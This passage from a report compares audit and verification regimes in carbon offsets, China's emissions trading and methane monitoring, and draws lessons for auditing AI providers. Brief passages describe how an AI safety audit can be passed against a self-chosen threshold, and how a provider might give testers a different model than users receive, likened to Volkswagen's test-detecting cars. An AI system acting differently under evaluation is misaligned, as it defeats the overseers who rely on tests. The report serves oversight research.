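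Other experiments had similar results. In a simulated company sale reported by the finance magazine CFO, students playing auditors consistently favoured their clients even though the researchers offered a reward for accuracy. Giles described another study in which financial auditors had to explain their reasoning to a panel. The researchers hoped this would reduce the auditors' bias, but it made them more biased.

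*The impossibility of auditor independence* (Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, 1997) argues that auditing brings out this bias because auditors know the client but not the people a bad audit would harm. Carbon offset auditors are in the same position, since a failed credit harms the climate in general. The bias also has more influence when the evidence is ambiguous, and a forecast of how much forest would have disappeared without the project is far more ambiguous than a meter reading.

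"Impossibility" is probably too strong, though. *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* reported that the bias disappeared when participants belonged to groups that put social pressure on them to pursue the group's goals. An audit firm with a strong professional culture might therefore at least partly resist the bias. These experiments also used simulated sales and accounting problems, so they show that the bias is likely among carbon auditors but don't measure its size.

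The two explanations call for different remedies. A fine or a back-check may deter an auditor who knowingly slants a report to keep a client, but an auditor who sincerely thinks the baseline is fair does not expect to be caught. Stricter rules that leave less to judgment would help in both cases.

### Verra's reply

Verra's *Beyond the Headlines*, published days after the study, said the researchers "appear to have worked backward from a predetermined conclusion". The researchers did start from projects with known problems. That would be a serious flaw in an estimate of how common over-crediting is, but it is a reasonable way to count the auditors involved in the known cases.

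Verra added that four auditors were responsible for most of the validations with identified problems, and that these made up less than 4% of its validated projects. The 95 projects are 3.8% of the 2,485 that Verra had registered, but independent research has not cleared most of the rest. The four auditors' share of the problems may also be large because a few firms do most of the work in this market. In the UN's older offset scheme, ten firms recently carried out about 99% of verifications, according to the *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026), by an expert group convened by ICVCM, which sets quality standards for carbon credits. To show that the four auditors were unusually careless, Verra would have to compare their share of the problem projects with their share of all projects.

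Some of Verra's other points are stronger. The cookstove projects came from C-Quest Capital, which in 2024 disclosed alleged fraud by its former chief executive. An auditor can easily miss fraud when the developer has made its records consistent. Verra also suspended four auditors over 37 rice projects, so it does sometimes punish poor work. But buyers were told that auditors guaranteed the credits, and in both cases auditors had approved credits the projects did not deserve.

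Verra has long disputed the evidence on forests as well. It called one well-known study discredited, and some critics argued that global satellite maps detect less deforestation than the local maps developers use, which would make baselines look inflated. Swinfield and colleagues found the opposite in 36 project areas, where the global map they used showed a median loss of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.17% in the developers' figures. With a different definition of forest, the two sources roughly agreed. The researchers could not repeat the test in the reference areas, because project documents rarely report deforestation there.

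Verra's best argument is that its methods have improved. Its new forest method, released in 2023, sets the baseline from average deforestation across a whole region, and independent data providers do the calculation, so developers can no longer pick a convenient reference area. Swinfield and colleagues called this a substantial improvement, but warned that the method still predicts future deforestation from the past, and that such predictions can be wrong by as much as 100%. They would prefer that credits be issued only after each project has been compared with matched controls. When Verra replied in July 2025, no project had completed registration under the new method, so there were no results to judge it by.

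Finally, Verra pointed out that the audited party pays in almost every industry, and asked, "Who else would?" In Gujarat, a central fund did.

### The auditors' reply

The International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies, which represents the auditors, said that its members assess whether projects conform to the registry's methods and rules, according to *Caveat emptor*, a post on REDD-Monitor, a website critical of offsets. The association said that issuing credits is "the responsibility of the program operator", meaning the registry.

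This description of the job is largely right. The ICVCM expert group, which included both Verra and the association, also found that auditors mainly check whether a project meets specified criteria, while outsiders sometimes take their approval as a judgment of the whole project. Registries encouraged that belief. Giles and Coglianese quote Verra as having said that auditors "ensure that a project's climate impacts are real and permanent".

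If auditors check only that a project followed the method, the registry has to check that the method gives accurate results, and the registry earns more when it issues more credits. Independent researchers did check the results, but often years after companies had used the credits to offset their emissions.

A narrow role also doesn't remove the auditor's bias, because deciding whether a project conforms takes judgment. Giles and Coglianese describe an auditor who saw unattended fires throughout the site of a forest project and still accepted a fire risk rating of zero, a decision that no flaw in the method explains.

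The expert group's proposals deal mainly with this second problem. They include rotating auditors, banning firms from advising and auditing the same client, and stopping developers from switching auditors while problems remain unresolved. The group discussed having registries pay auditors directly but did not recommend it. These changes could make auditors check conformity more honestly, but in the forest example, even an honest auditor would have to approve 320,000 credits if the reference area met the registry's rules.

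The association's reply matters even more when an auditor checks a company against its own framework. In the offset market, developers follow rules written by the registry, whereas a company that writes its own safety framework chooses the test, the pass mark and the exceptions. Suppose an AI provider's framework allows it to release a model that completes fewer than 20% of a set of dangerous tasks. An auditor confirms that the provider ran the test and that the model completed 18%, and the provider truthfully announces that it passed an independent audit. The auditor has not established that the tasks would reveal a dangerous model, or that 20% is a safe limit. To check those assumptions, someone would have to test the framework's conclusions against outside evidence, as researchers did when they compared forest baselines with real forests.

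## China's carbon market: falsified coal samples and the checks added afterwards

Power station emissions are easier to check than carbon offsets, which require an auditor to judge what would have happened without a project. The emissions come from coal that someone bought, weighed and burned, but calculating them also requires a laboratory test of the coal's carbon content. China's national carbon market opened in July 2021 with about 2,160 power companies. Eight months later, the environment ministry accused a consultant, a laboratory and two verifiers of faking such tests or ignoring obvious problems in the reports.

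### What a laboratory result was worth

Chinese power plants calculate their emissions with a formula close to the European one. The Ministry of Ecology and Environment's *Guidelines for Accounting and Reporting Corporate Greenhouse Gas Emissions* sets it out for power plants:

emissions = coal burned × heat per tonne × carbon per unit of heat × oxidation rate × 44/12

The ministry fixes the oxidation rate at 99% for all coal. The final fraction, 44/12, converts the mass of carbon into the mass of carbon dioxide, since a carbon atom weighs 12 units and a carbon dioxide molecule weighs 44. A plant with no valid test of its coal's carbon content had to use a default value of 0.03356 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule.

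The ministry set the default high so that plants would test their coal. *Difference Analysis of Coal Carbon Emission Coefficient in China* (2025) gives the official average for bituminous coal, a common power station fuel, as 0.02618. The default is 28% higher. *Differences in Carbon Content per Unit Calorific Value among Coal Types* (Si, Song and Si, 2026) reports tests of the coal delivered to a power plant. The averages ranged from 0.02646 for the best coal to 0.03018 for cheap, ashy coal, all below the default.

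Suppose a plant burns a million tonnes of bituminous coal a year at 20 gigajoules per tonne:

| | Default value | Typical test result |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon per gigajoule | 0.03356 tonnes | 0.02618 tonnes |
| Carbon dioxide reported | 2.44 million tonnes | 1.90 million tonnes |

The test result lowers the plant's reported emissions by about 536,000 tonnes. Plants receive free allowances based on their output and a benchmark, buy more if their emissions exceed those allowances, and can sell any they have left. S&P Global (2022) gave the allowance price as 55 to 60 yuan per tonne. If the plant would need an allowance for each unreported tonne, the test result is worth about 29 to 32 million yuan a year, or more than $4 million.

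The ministry announced the default in December 2019, too late for plants to start testing that year's coal. An opinion article in Dialogue Earth, *Better data is key to success of China's carbon market*, notes that some observers blamed this timing for the fraud. A plant that had thrown away its 2019 samples could no longer get a genuine result, so it had to accept the default or fake a test.

For many plants, a fake result was therefore probably closer to the truth than the default. But a plant that burned coal with a carbon content of 0.030 could also claim 0.0265 and understate its emissions by 12%, and nobody could disprove the claim without a sample.

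### Firms and verifiers in the pilot markets

China had tried out carbon trading in five cities and two provinces from 2013. Researchers at Chinese and American universities obtained records from two of these pilots, Beijing and Hubei, and compared what firms first reported with the figures that verifiers later approved:

discrepancy = (firm's figure − verified figure) ÷ verified figure

The Beijing data cover 403 organisations, including hospitals and universities as well as factories, over four years. The average discrepancy fell from 17% for 2012 to 4% for 2014 and 2015. In Hubei it was 6% for 2014 and 5% for 2015, a change that could be due to chance. The Hubei figures cover only 63 of the 164 firms in the market, because many of the others never submitted their own reports. Those firms were probably worse at accounting, so the true discrepancy may have been larger.

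The researchers thought the improvement in Beijing came mostly from learning. They read 1,612 confidential verification reports and counted the mistakes in them, such as misread meters and forgotten equipment. The average fell from 3.7 to 1.9 mistakes per firm, and firms with more mistakes had larger discrepancies. A few firms had reported up to 1,000 times too much, mainly because they confused units.

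They also looked for signs of cheating. A firm's 2012 emissions determined how many free allowances it would later receive, so firms gained by overstating emissions for that year and understating them for the following years. By 2014, discrepancies had shrunk, both those that favoured the firms and those that hurt them. For the 2015 reports, Beijing stopped assigning and paying verifiers and had firms choose and pay their own. Fewer than a third changed verifier, and the researchers found no sign that firms switched after an unfavourable result or moved to more lenient verifiers.

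However, a small discrepancy shows only that the firm and the verifier agree. An honest firm that has learned the rules will match its verifier's figure, and so will a firm that has bribed its verifier. A firm may also have learned which records verifiers check and made only those consistent. The verifiers usually spent a day on site, reading the firm's fuel invoices and energy bills and checking its meters. They did not measure pollution themselves, as the colleges in Gujarat did. If a laboratory report was false, the firm and the verifier could both copy the same false number, and the discrepancy would be zero.

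For 2015, Beijing also had three experts grade every verification report and paid a different verifier to visit about a third of the firms, including those with poor reports. The visits uncovered no manipulation. They resembled Gujarat's back-checks, except that the city did not choose the firms at random. The researchers still cautioned that China's ability to detect collusion was "largely untested", and they had only one year of data from firms that chose their own verifiers.

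### The 2022 exposure

The first case in the national market became public in July 2021, just before trading began, when the city of Wuhai in Inner Mongolia released documents showing that the authorities had punished a company for falsifying its data, according to Carbon Pulse's *Municipal govt confirms company caught falsifying China ETS data* (2021). Dialogue Earth describes an Inner Mongolian power plant that altered the dates of its coal tests, affecting at least a million tonnes of allowances worth $7 million.

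The ministry then sent 31 teams around the country between October and December 2021. They sampled and tested coal and compared companies' data with their reporting forms, as described in Dialogue Earth's *Environment ministry slams companies for falsified emissions data*. In March 2022 the ministry named four companies. S&P Global (2022) and Hou (2022), in *Monitoring companies slammed for enabling false carbon emission reports*, gave the details:

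| Company | Role | What the ministry found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhongtan Nengtou | Consultant to power companies | Advised clients to prepare fake coal samples, forged test reports, and misreported coal use and heat supply |
| Liaoning Dongmei | Testing laboratory | Received samples in one batch but issued a separate report for each month, with false sampling and testing dates |
| SinoCarbon | Verifier | Had staff sign reports on checks they had not done, and overlooked faked tests and calculation errors |
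| Qingdao Xinuo | Verifier | Mostly walked around the sites taking photographs, and claimed to have checked coal records that did not exist |

The charges varied in seriousness. Reuters corrected *China slams firms for falsifying carbon data* (2022) to clarify that not every accusation applied to every company. SinoCarbon admitted negligence, but said Covid-19 quarantine rules had disrupted its work and power companies had deceived it with false documents. The other three firms did not respond to S&P Global.

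The consultant Zhongtan promised in its contracts to turn a client's shortage of allowances into a profit. The ministry said Zhongtan told some clients to prepare fake monthly coal samples for 2019 and 2020, knowing they had not kept the real ones.

The inspectors could not determine what a plant had burned in 2019 by testing its coal in 2021, so they had to compare records. Some of Zhongtan's projects had several sets of production and coal quality reports with different values. Monthly test reports also made no sense if the plant had delivered all its coal samples at once. It is unclear from the news reports which comparison exposed which company, but most of the findings involve a document that conflicted with another record or with what had happened.

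The plants hired the consultant, but provincial governments chose and paid the verifiers, who still did poor work. An opinion article in Dialogue Earth attributed this to tight verification budgets, a preference for local firms and unsettled qualification requirements. The provinces had taken the choice of verifier away from the plants, as Gujarat did, but had not reliably added Gujarat's adequate fees and frequent back-checks.

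More than 99% of companies met their obligations in the market's first cycle. This compliance figure did not expose false reporting, because a company could comply by handing over enough allowances to cover the emissions it reported, even if the report was false.

### Monthly records and retained samples

The ministry's main response was to collect evidence sooner. From April 2022, plants had to upload their fuel data and original records within 40 days of the end of each month, according to the ministry's explanation of its 2022 notice on emission reports. They also had to have an accredited laboratory test their coal's carbon content. The accounting guidelines require plants to keep coal samples for at least a year, so inspectors who doubt a result should now be able to retest the coal. Plants must also keep the original records behind their reports for five years.

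The laboratory must measure heat, hydrogen, sulphur and moisture on the same sample as carbon, so that officials can check the results against each other. Si and colleagues found that carbon content rises almost in a straight line with heat content, so an invented carbon figure may not match a genuine heat figure. This check is rough, because the carbon per unit of heat differed by about 14% between the best and the ashiest coal. It also cannot show that the sample came from the coal the plant burned.

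The ministry also lowered the very high default value, which reduced the reward for faking a test. But a default that is too low would let plants with dirty coal save money by not testing. The guidelines partly prevent this by forbidding plants that have already tested their coal from going back to the default.

A rule change in June 2022 gave plants a new way to understate their emissions. Plants with at least three monthly test results in a year could use the average of those results for the months they had not tested. Suppose a plant gets the same amount of heat from coal each month, and the coal has a carbon content of 0.0265 for three months and 0.030 for the other nine. If the plant tests only in the three lower-carbon months, it reports 0.0265 for the whole year, while the true average is 0.0291. It therefore understates its emissions by 9% without falsifying any results. More detailed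 guidelines on reporting and verification took effect in 2023, as Xue reported in the South China Morning Post.

### Fines that exceed the gain

Under the rules of early 2021, the maximum fine for false reporting was 30,000 yuan, according to Sustainable Investor. Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation* cites a company in Anhui province that had to pay 20,000 yuan. The plant in the worked example could have saved about a thousand times the maximum fine, though it also risked a cut in its allowances if it failed to correct the problem.

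Regulations that China introduced in 2024 set fines of five to ten times the illegal gain, with minimum fines for cases where officials cannot calculate the gain. They cover consultants and verifiers as well as power companies. Dünnenberger and colleagues note that verifiers can also lose the right to work in the market. The plant in the example would now face a fine of roughly 150 to 300 million yuan.

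If the plant keeps the gain from cheating after paying the fine, a fine of five times the gain makes cheating unprofitable on average only when the chance of being caught is above 20%. With a fine of ten times the gain, the chance has to be above 10%. So the heavier fines still depend on the monthly checks to catch false reports.

### Whether the data improved

Dünnenberger and colleagues reported in September 2026 that the reforms had made fraud markedly harder. Their source was an interview with an unnamed representative of a development organisation, who also said that most errors were honest and became rarer as operators gained experience. This is informed opinion and does not measure how many reports are false.

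Chongqing has 32 power companies in the carbon market. District officials check that each company's monthly submission is complete, and the city's specialists then examine the data. For 2024 the specialists found 286 problems and sent submissions back 203 times, according to the Chongqing environment bureau's *Circular on Monthly Electronic Filing by the Power Sector in 2024*. Most of the problems involved missing documents or documents that did not support the reported numbers.

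In its earlier circular on January and February 2024, the bureau counted 75 of these problems at 19 of the companies. If the annual total includes them, the average fell from about 38 problems a month to 21 over the rest of the year. Companies may have been learning, as in the Beijing pilot, or they may have learned which documents the reviewers wanted. The districts had noticed only one problem in January and February, so not every level of review was working.

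The reviewers checked whether numbers matched documents, so they would not necessarily catch a plant that submitted a sample of cleaner coal with perfect paperwork. Only rechecking the coal itself would show how common that is. Officials can see the national market's data but the public cannot, so outside researchers cannot easily look for suspicious patterns.

The market has also grown to 3,680 companies and now covers steel, cement and aluminium, where many operators are new to the rules. Their verifiers have until 31 December 2026 to submit the 2025 reports. As of September 2026, no accreditation body had accredited China's verifiers.

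### Verifiers paid by operators in Europe

European plants, unlike Chinese ones, choose and pay their own verifiers. National bodies accredit those verifiers and review one another's work. The EU requires verification even for plants that continuously measure the gas in their chimneys, because instruments can fail or leave gaps in the data.

There seems to be no independent estimate of how often verified European reports are wrong. An expert whom Dünnenberger and colleagues interviewed called the data "one of the best information bases we can imagine" and said that inconsistencies arose only occasionally. Dialogue Earth mentions major frauds in the European market's early years, but the best-known were tax fraud and theft of allowances rather than false emissions reports. When the market began, Germany did not yet have any verified reports, and it overestimated the emissions the market covered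 there by about 20 million tonnes.

Evidence from Canada suggests that accredited verifiers miss errors. Alberta has a small, risk-based sample of reports verified a second time and finds errors that the first verifier overlooked. Officials there find errors both in the companies' favor and against them, which suggests ordinary mistakes more than self-reporting bias. Quebec's government rechecks all of its roughly 130 reports every year and regularly finds mistakes, particularly in the parts that verifiers do not have to examine.

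European plants would find it hard to hide large amounts of fuel. A plant that burned 40,000 tonnes of coal and reported 36,000 would have to explain why its report didn't match the supplier's invoices and the change in its stockpile. Where fuel is taxed, the tax authority also has a record. The EU's new market for heating and transport fuels uses such records directly by requiring fuel suppliers, instead of millions of drivers and households, to report the quantities they sell.

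National energy statistics are a weaker check on false reports, because the amount one plant misreports is tiny compared with a country's total fuel use. The statistics can also be wrong. China once revised its coal consumption figure for a single year upwards by as much as 14%.

None of these records shows the carbon content of the coal. Large European plants generally have to sample their fuel, so a false sample could deceive European and Chinese verifiers alike. Researchers and journalists could help by looking for plants whose coal seems improbably low in carbon. The EU publishes each plant's total emissions every year but releases the more detailed data only about three years later.

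## Methane from oil and gas: company inventories compared with aircraft and satellite measurements

In China's carbon market, outsiders could not tell what coal a power plant had burned. Methane, the main ingredient of natural gas, is easier to check because it escapes from wells and pipelines into open air, where researchers can measure it without the operator's permission. They have done this on a large scale since the 2010s, mostly in the United States, and have usually found much more methane than official estimates suggested. The gas matters because, tonne for tonne, it warms the climate about 80 times as much as carbon dioxide over 20 years.

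### Emission factors and rare large leaks

Companies and governments usually estimate methane emissions from the bottom up. They count the equipment of each type and multiply by an emission factor, the average amount that one such item releases:

emissions = number of items × emission factor

The factor comes from measurements that someone once made on a sample. This works well for equipment that always leaks about the same amount, but oil and gas sites differ enormously. A site where everything works may leak very little, while one with a stuck valve or a flare that has gone out can release a hundred times as much. Suppose a company has 1,000 well sites:

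| | Sites | Leak per site (kg per hour) | Total (kg per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 990 | 2 | 1,980 |
| With a large leak | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| All sites | 1,000 | 3.98 on average | 3,980 |

The worst 1% of sites emit half of the gas. Suppose researchers set the emission factor by measuring 30 sites at random. The chance that none of the 30 has a large leak is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The factor is then 2 kilograms an hour per site, and the company reports 2,000 kilograms an hour, about half of what it emits. If the sample includes one large leak, the factor rises to 8.6 and the estimate to 8,600, more than double the actual emissions. A small sample therefore usually gives a figure that is too low and occasionally one that is far too high, which the researchers may be tempted to discard as a fluke.

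Top-down measurement starts from the gas in the air. Methane absorbs particular wavelengths of infrared light, so analysts can use an instrument on an aircraft or satellite to estimate how much of it is in a plume. They then need the wind speed to turn that amount into a rate:

emission rate = extra methane in the plume × wind speed ÷ length of the plume

If a plume 1 kilometre long contains 50 kilograms of extra methane and the wind is blowing at 14.4 kilometres an hour, the source is emitting 720 kilograms an hour. An error in the wind speed causes the same percentage error in this estimate. At 18 kilometres an hour, the same plume would mean emissions of 900 kilograms an hour. But analysts do not need the company's equipment list, and they can measure a leak that the company does not know about.

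### Surveys of American oil and gas fields

*Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2018), an early national comparison, estimated that the industry emitted 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, give or take 2 million. This was 2.3% of the gas produced, compared with the 1.4% estimated by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The researchers used ground measurements of whole facilities instead of single components, so a large leak anywhere on a site counted. The sample included more than 400 well pads in six basins, along with facilities further down the supply chain (Energize Weekly, *Methane leak rate at oil and gas operations 60 percent higher*, 2018). The researchers checked the results against aircraft observations in areas with about 30% of US gas production.

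*US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues, 2024) combined data from 15 aerial campaigns over six regions that produced 52% of the country's onshore oil and 29% of its gas. Because aircraft cannot detect the smallest leaks, the researchers estimated these with simulations based on ground data. The average leak rate was about 3% of gas production, roughly three times the official estimate. Emissions were concentrated at a small share of sites, as in the invented example. Sherwin told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that in most cases about 1% of sites were responsible for around half of the emissions.

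Leak rates varied widely around the average, from 0.75% in a region rich in gas to 9.63% in a fast-growing region where companies were mainly after oil. In the parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado that the aircraft covered, the estimates were no higher than the EPA's, according to Technology Networks. Multiplying a single company's reported emissions by three therefore wouldn't reliably give its actual emissions.

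The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American campaign group that also organised the fieldwork behind the 2018 estimate, flew its own instrument over 12 basins in 2023. After subtracting methane from other sources such as coal mines, EDF estimated emissions at more than four times the EPA's figure, with losses ranging from under 1% to nearly 8% of production. The three ratios, 1.6, 3 and 4, all indicate that the official figures were too low overall. They do not show that leaks grew, because the surveys covered different places and years.

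More recent work extends the comparison beyond the United States. The 2024 paper *Modeling Methane Intensity of Oil and Gas Upstream Activities by Production Profile* describes a substantial discrepancy in the United Kingdom's national inventory. In November 2026, Harvard's Salata Institute described satellite data suggesting that some countries miscount their methane (*An audit from orbit*). The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) found a "substantial gap" between companies' reports and field studies, even among companies that have promised to improve their data. UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* puts those companies' reported emissions at 2.5 million tonnes, although they produce 39% of the world's oil and gas. The 2018 estimate for the United States alone was five times as high. Part of the difference reflects lower emissions, because these companies have more offshore platforms, which leak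 less.

### Wrong factors and false reports

A company can report a low figure because it honestly used a bad method or because it lied. Suppose the company with 1,000 sites follows the rules exactly and reports 2,000 kilograms an hour. A second company has identical sites but leaves 200 of them off its list and reports 1,600. An aircraft crew would measure about 3,980 kilograms an hour at each company's sites. The measurements would show that both reports are too low, but not why.

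An auditor could catch a company that left emission sources off its list by comparing the list with permits or production records. A company that used an inaccurate emission factor would pass the audit, as over-credited forest projects passed theirs, unless someone tested the factor itself.

Most of the American gap probably comes from the way inventories are compiled. Alvarez and colleagues thought inventories were too low because they left out emissions from equipment that was malfunctioning or otherwise operating abnormally. Gabrielle Pétron, an atmospheric scientist who did not take part in the 2024 study, told AP (2024) that "most 'official' accounting" did not count the largest leaks. These comparisons used the government's national estimates, not any one company's report, so they cannot show that a particular company misled anyone.

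Companies that measure emissions from their own equipment sometimes find that their earlier estimates were too low. Jonah, an American gas producer, tested the enclosed burners it used to destroy waste gas and found higher emissions than it had estimated. It then looked into adjusting the air flow to make the burners work better. Jonah publicised this, which suggests that it was not trying to hide its emissions.

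In the Argentine province of Neuquén, a satellite alert led officials to inspect a site where the operator had been releasing gas without burning it. This contradicted what the operator had first told them. UNEP's account does not establish whether the operator lied or its staff had not noticed that the flare was out.

The distinction also weakens over time. A company that uses a standard factor because it has no better estimate has made an honest error. If its own survey later finds twice as much methane and it keeps reporting the standard figure, it is still following the method but knows the figure is wrong.

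### CFC-11: a factory that nobody declared

The clearest case of an atmospheric measurement exposing hidden production involved CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to end its production worldwide by 2010 and to report what they still made. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006.

In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues published evidence in *Nature* that someone was still making CFC-11. The gas lasts for decades in the air, so its concentration should have kept falling steadily as the old gas broke down, but the fall slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%.

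The apparent increase had possible innocent explanations. Old refrigerators and buildings still contain CFC-11 and release it slowly, and changes in upper-atmosphere winds can affect readings at the surface. The researchers found that the winds might account for up to half of the apparent increase, and that old stocks were unlikely to suddenly leak so much faster. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source in the north.

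A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace the gas. Annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, which accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 said they used CFC-11. China stepped up its inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase.

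An auditor who checked every declared chemical plant would have missed the illegal ones, because they were not on any list. As with Iraq's nuclear programme, inspectors needed a reason to look beyond the declarations. Here atmospheric measurements provided one, much as outside reports can reveal an AI incident that a provider left out.

CFC-11 was unusually well suited to this check because there was no legal production, so any unexplained rise was suspicious. Methane is harder to check this way because it comes from cattle, rice fields, wetlands and rubbish dumps as well as from gas wells. Even for CFC-11, the source of the remaining increase is uncertain, because large parts of the world have no monitoring station nearby.

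### Five levels of company reporting

The Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0 (OGMP 2.0) tries to fix the method inside companies' own reports. UNEP runs it, and companies join voluntarily. By November 2026 it had 164 members with 43% of world oil and gas production, according to Anadolu Ajansı, the Turkish news agency. Members start with rough estimates and are supposed to move up through five levels:

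| Level | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | One figure for a whole asset or country |
| 2 | Figures for a few broad categories of emissions |
| 3 | Figures for each detailed type of source, using generic emission factors |
| 4 | The same detail, using the company's own measurements or advanced engineering calculations |
| 5 | Level 4, checked against measurements of whole sites |

The last step is called reconciliation. At Level 4, staff measure the sources they know about and add up the results. For Level 5, the company also measures total emissions from a representative sample of whole sites, for example with a drone. If the sources at a site add up to 12 kilograms an hour and the drone measures 30, the company has to explain the other 18. A flare may have gone out, the drone may have measured a brief release during maintenance, or one of the measurements may be wrong.

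UNEP reports that the whole-site surveys sometimes confirmed the Level 4 figures and sometimes revealed extra sources or large discrepancies. The discrepancies seemed more common at onshore wells and the facilities that collect gas from them. In 2025, UNEP accepted 238 (82%) of the 289 assets that companies submitted at Level 5, up from 35% of 187 the year before. UNEP attributes the rise to companies learning how to reconcile the two estimates, but acceptance means only that the estimates agree or that the company has explained the difference.

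Reconciling the two measurements cross-checks the method, but the company usually organises both. Shell, for instance, carried out more than 650 site measurements in 2024. UNEP checks the submissions for gaps and odd trends, and compares some with satellite data and scientific studies. It was still working with auditors on a protocol for outside verification of Level 5 reports.

UNEP's "Gold Standard" label is also easy to misread, because a company can qualify while some of its assets are still below Level 5. Companies with 17% of world production held the label in 2025, but only about 7% of production was at Level 5.

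Outsiders can check very little of this. Members submit figures for each asset in confidence, and UNEP publishes only totals unless a member agrees to release more. In 2025, 22 companies agreed, and their published figures for individual assets came to 18,700 tonnes, less than 1% of what members reported. A researcher with a satellite image of a leaking site can therefore rarely look up what the operator reported.

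### Satellite alerts and the replies

UNEP also runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which tells governments and companies about large leaks. Wide-view satellites first find areas with unusually high methane, and higher-resolution instruments then locate the source. Software trained on past images picks out possible plumes for analysts to check. When the source is an oil or gas site, UNEP notifies a government contact and, if the operator is a member of OGMP 2.0, the company as well.

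Some of the repairs were simple. At a Libyan field in June 2025, strong winds blew out a flare, and the operator relit it after about four hours. In Kazakhstan, workers without special equipment used soap foam to find a leaking valve and replaced it. In Turkmenistan, a worn pipeline appeared in several satellite images between July 2024 and June 2025 before the state gas company repaired it.

Most alerts still go unanswered. At the end of 2024, UNEP said 1% had received a response. The rate was 12% in 2025, and Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) put it at 13% in July 2026. Part of the increase may come from a change in how UNEP counts alerts. It used to send an alert for each plume, and one site can produce many plumes. It now sends one for each source. New Energy World describes the current rate as the share of sources, over 12 months, for which UNEP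 received a response.

A response also doesn't have to include a repair. It counts if the contact explains what caused the leak and what has been done about it, even if nothing has been done yet. By November 2026, UNEP had confirmed action on 46 major sources in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026).

The differences between countries suggest that a lack of equipment is not the main obstacle to responding to alerts. Yemen's national oil company had no methane detectors and was working in a country at war, but it responded to every alert. Oman and Argentina responded to nearly all of theirs. The United States responded to 2%, according to Earthworks, a campaign group, although it had about a tenth of the large oil and gas leaks that the system tracked. UNEP wants countries to respond to 80% of alerts by 2030,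 and Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026) reported that ten countries had reached that rate.

### What aircraft and satellites miss

Satellites detect only leaks above about 100 kilograms an hour. In the example with 1,000 sites, they could find the ten large leaks but would miss the other 1,980 kilograms, while the company's inventory would have roughly the opposite problem. The International Energy Agency's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that satellites detected more than 5 million tonnes from large events in 2025. The agency estimated fossil fuel emissions at about 120 million tonnes for 2023, so the satellites probably detected only a few percent of the total. A satellite image that shows no methane is therefore weak evidence that a site isn't leaking.

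Many leaks also start and stop. If a satellite passes over a site once a day, and a flare goes out for four hours at a random time, the chance of seeing the leak is 4 ÷ 24, or 17%, even in perfect weather. One pass can greatly overstate or understate a single site's emissions. A survey of thousands of sites can still give a good total, because it catches some leaks and misses others, but the total can be biased if leaks follow a daily pattern. Most of the satellites pass over at around noon. The Durango Herald notes that the aircraft in the 2024 study measured only in the daytime, and that emissions could be lower at night.

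Attributing methane to one company is harder than detecting it. Satellites that measure whole regions cannot separate the emissions of neighbouring operators, and those that can pick out a single site detect only its largest leaks. The 2024 study did not identify the companies in its aerial measurements, so readers could not compare the measurements with individual companies' reports.

Better instruments also make it hard to follow a trend. In November 2026, after the launch of the methane satellite Tanager-2, Schmeisser and Gordon warned in *The More We Look, the More We Find* that improved detection might raise emission estimates. Companies have the same problem when they replace generic emission factors with measurements. OGMP 2.0 members reported 2.5 million tonnes in 2025, up from 2 million the year before. A higher figure from a company that has started measuring may be a sign of honesty.

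### Reporting rules in the United States and Europe

Large emitters in the United States report to the EPA under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, whose rules for oil and gas are known as Subpart W. In 2024 the agency revised those rules to include large releases of at least 100 kilograms an hour, which would have closed part of the gap between company inventories and aircraft measurements. In September 2025 it proposed ending most of the program and suspending oil and gas reporting until 2034. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) describes companies trying to weaken the methane rules while keeping the federal system, which they rely on.

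President Trump announced in October 2026 that he was ending his predecessor's methane regulations, days after a satellite found a large plume from oil and gas wells near the site of his speech. Colman, Weise and Schonhardt (2026), in *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug*, also reported that the EPA was about to remove penalties for the largest leaks. If the EPA does so, an operator could receive a precise satellite image of its leak and have no legal reason to act on it.

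The European Union's methane regulation, adopted in 2024, builds on OGMP 2.0. Producers in the EU must move from estimates to measurements of sources and whole sites, and independent verifiers check their reports. The EU imports most of its oil and gas, so the regulation also requires importers to show that their suppliers face equivalent monitoring, reporting and verification.

Importers warned that they might not find enough fuel that met the standard, while conflict in the Middle East was pushing up prices. On 19 November 2026, negotiators agreed to delay the importers' obligations from January 2027 to January 2029, and reports on methane per unit of energy from August 2028 to August 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* (2026). The European Parliament approved the delay a week later by 341 votes to 224,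 but the delay still needed formal endorsement, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* (2026).

Well-measured fuel was less scarce than the worry about supply might suggest, though the worry had some basis. UNEP calculated in 2025 that production at Level 5 was already more than double the EU's net gas imports. Europe could not have bought all of it, because much of it was oil, or gas already committed to other buyers.

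## Model versions: is the model that was tested the one users receive?

An AI provider could give testers one model and customers another. Volkswagen did something similar when it built diesel cars that ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted heavily on the road. Regulators at the time tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed pattern of speeds that every manufacturer knew in advance.

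### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

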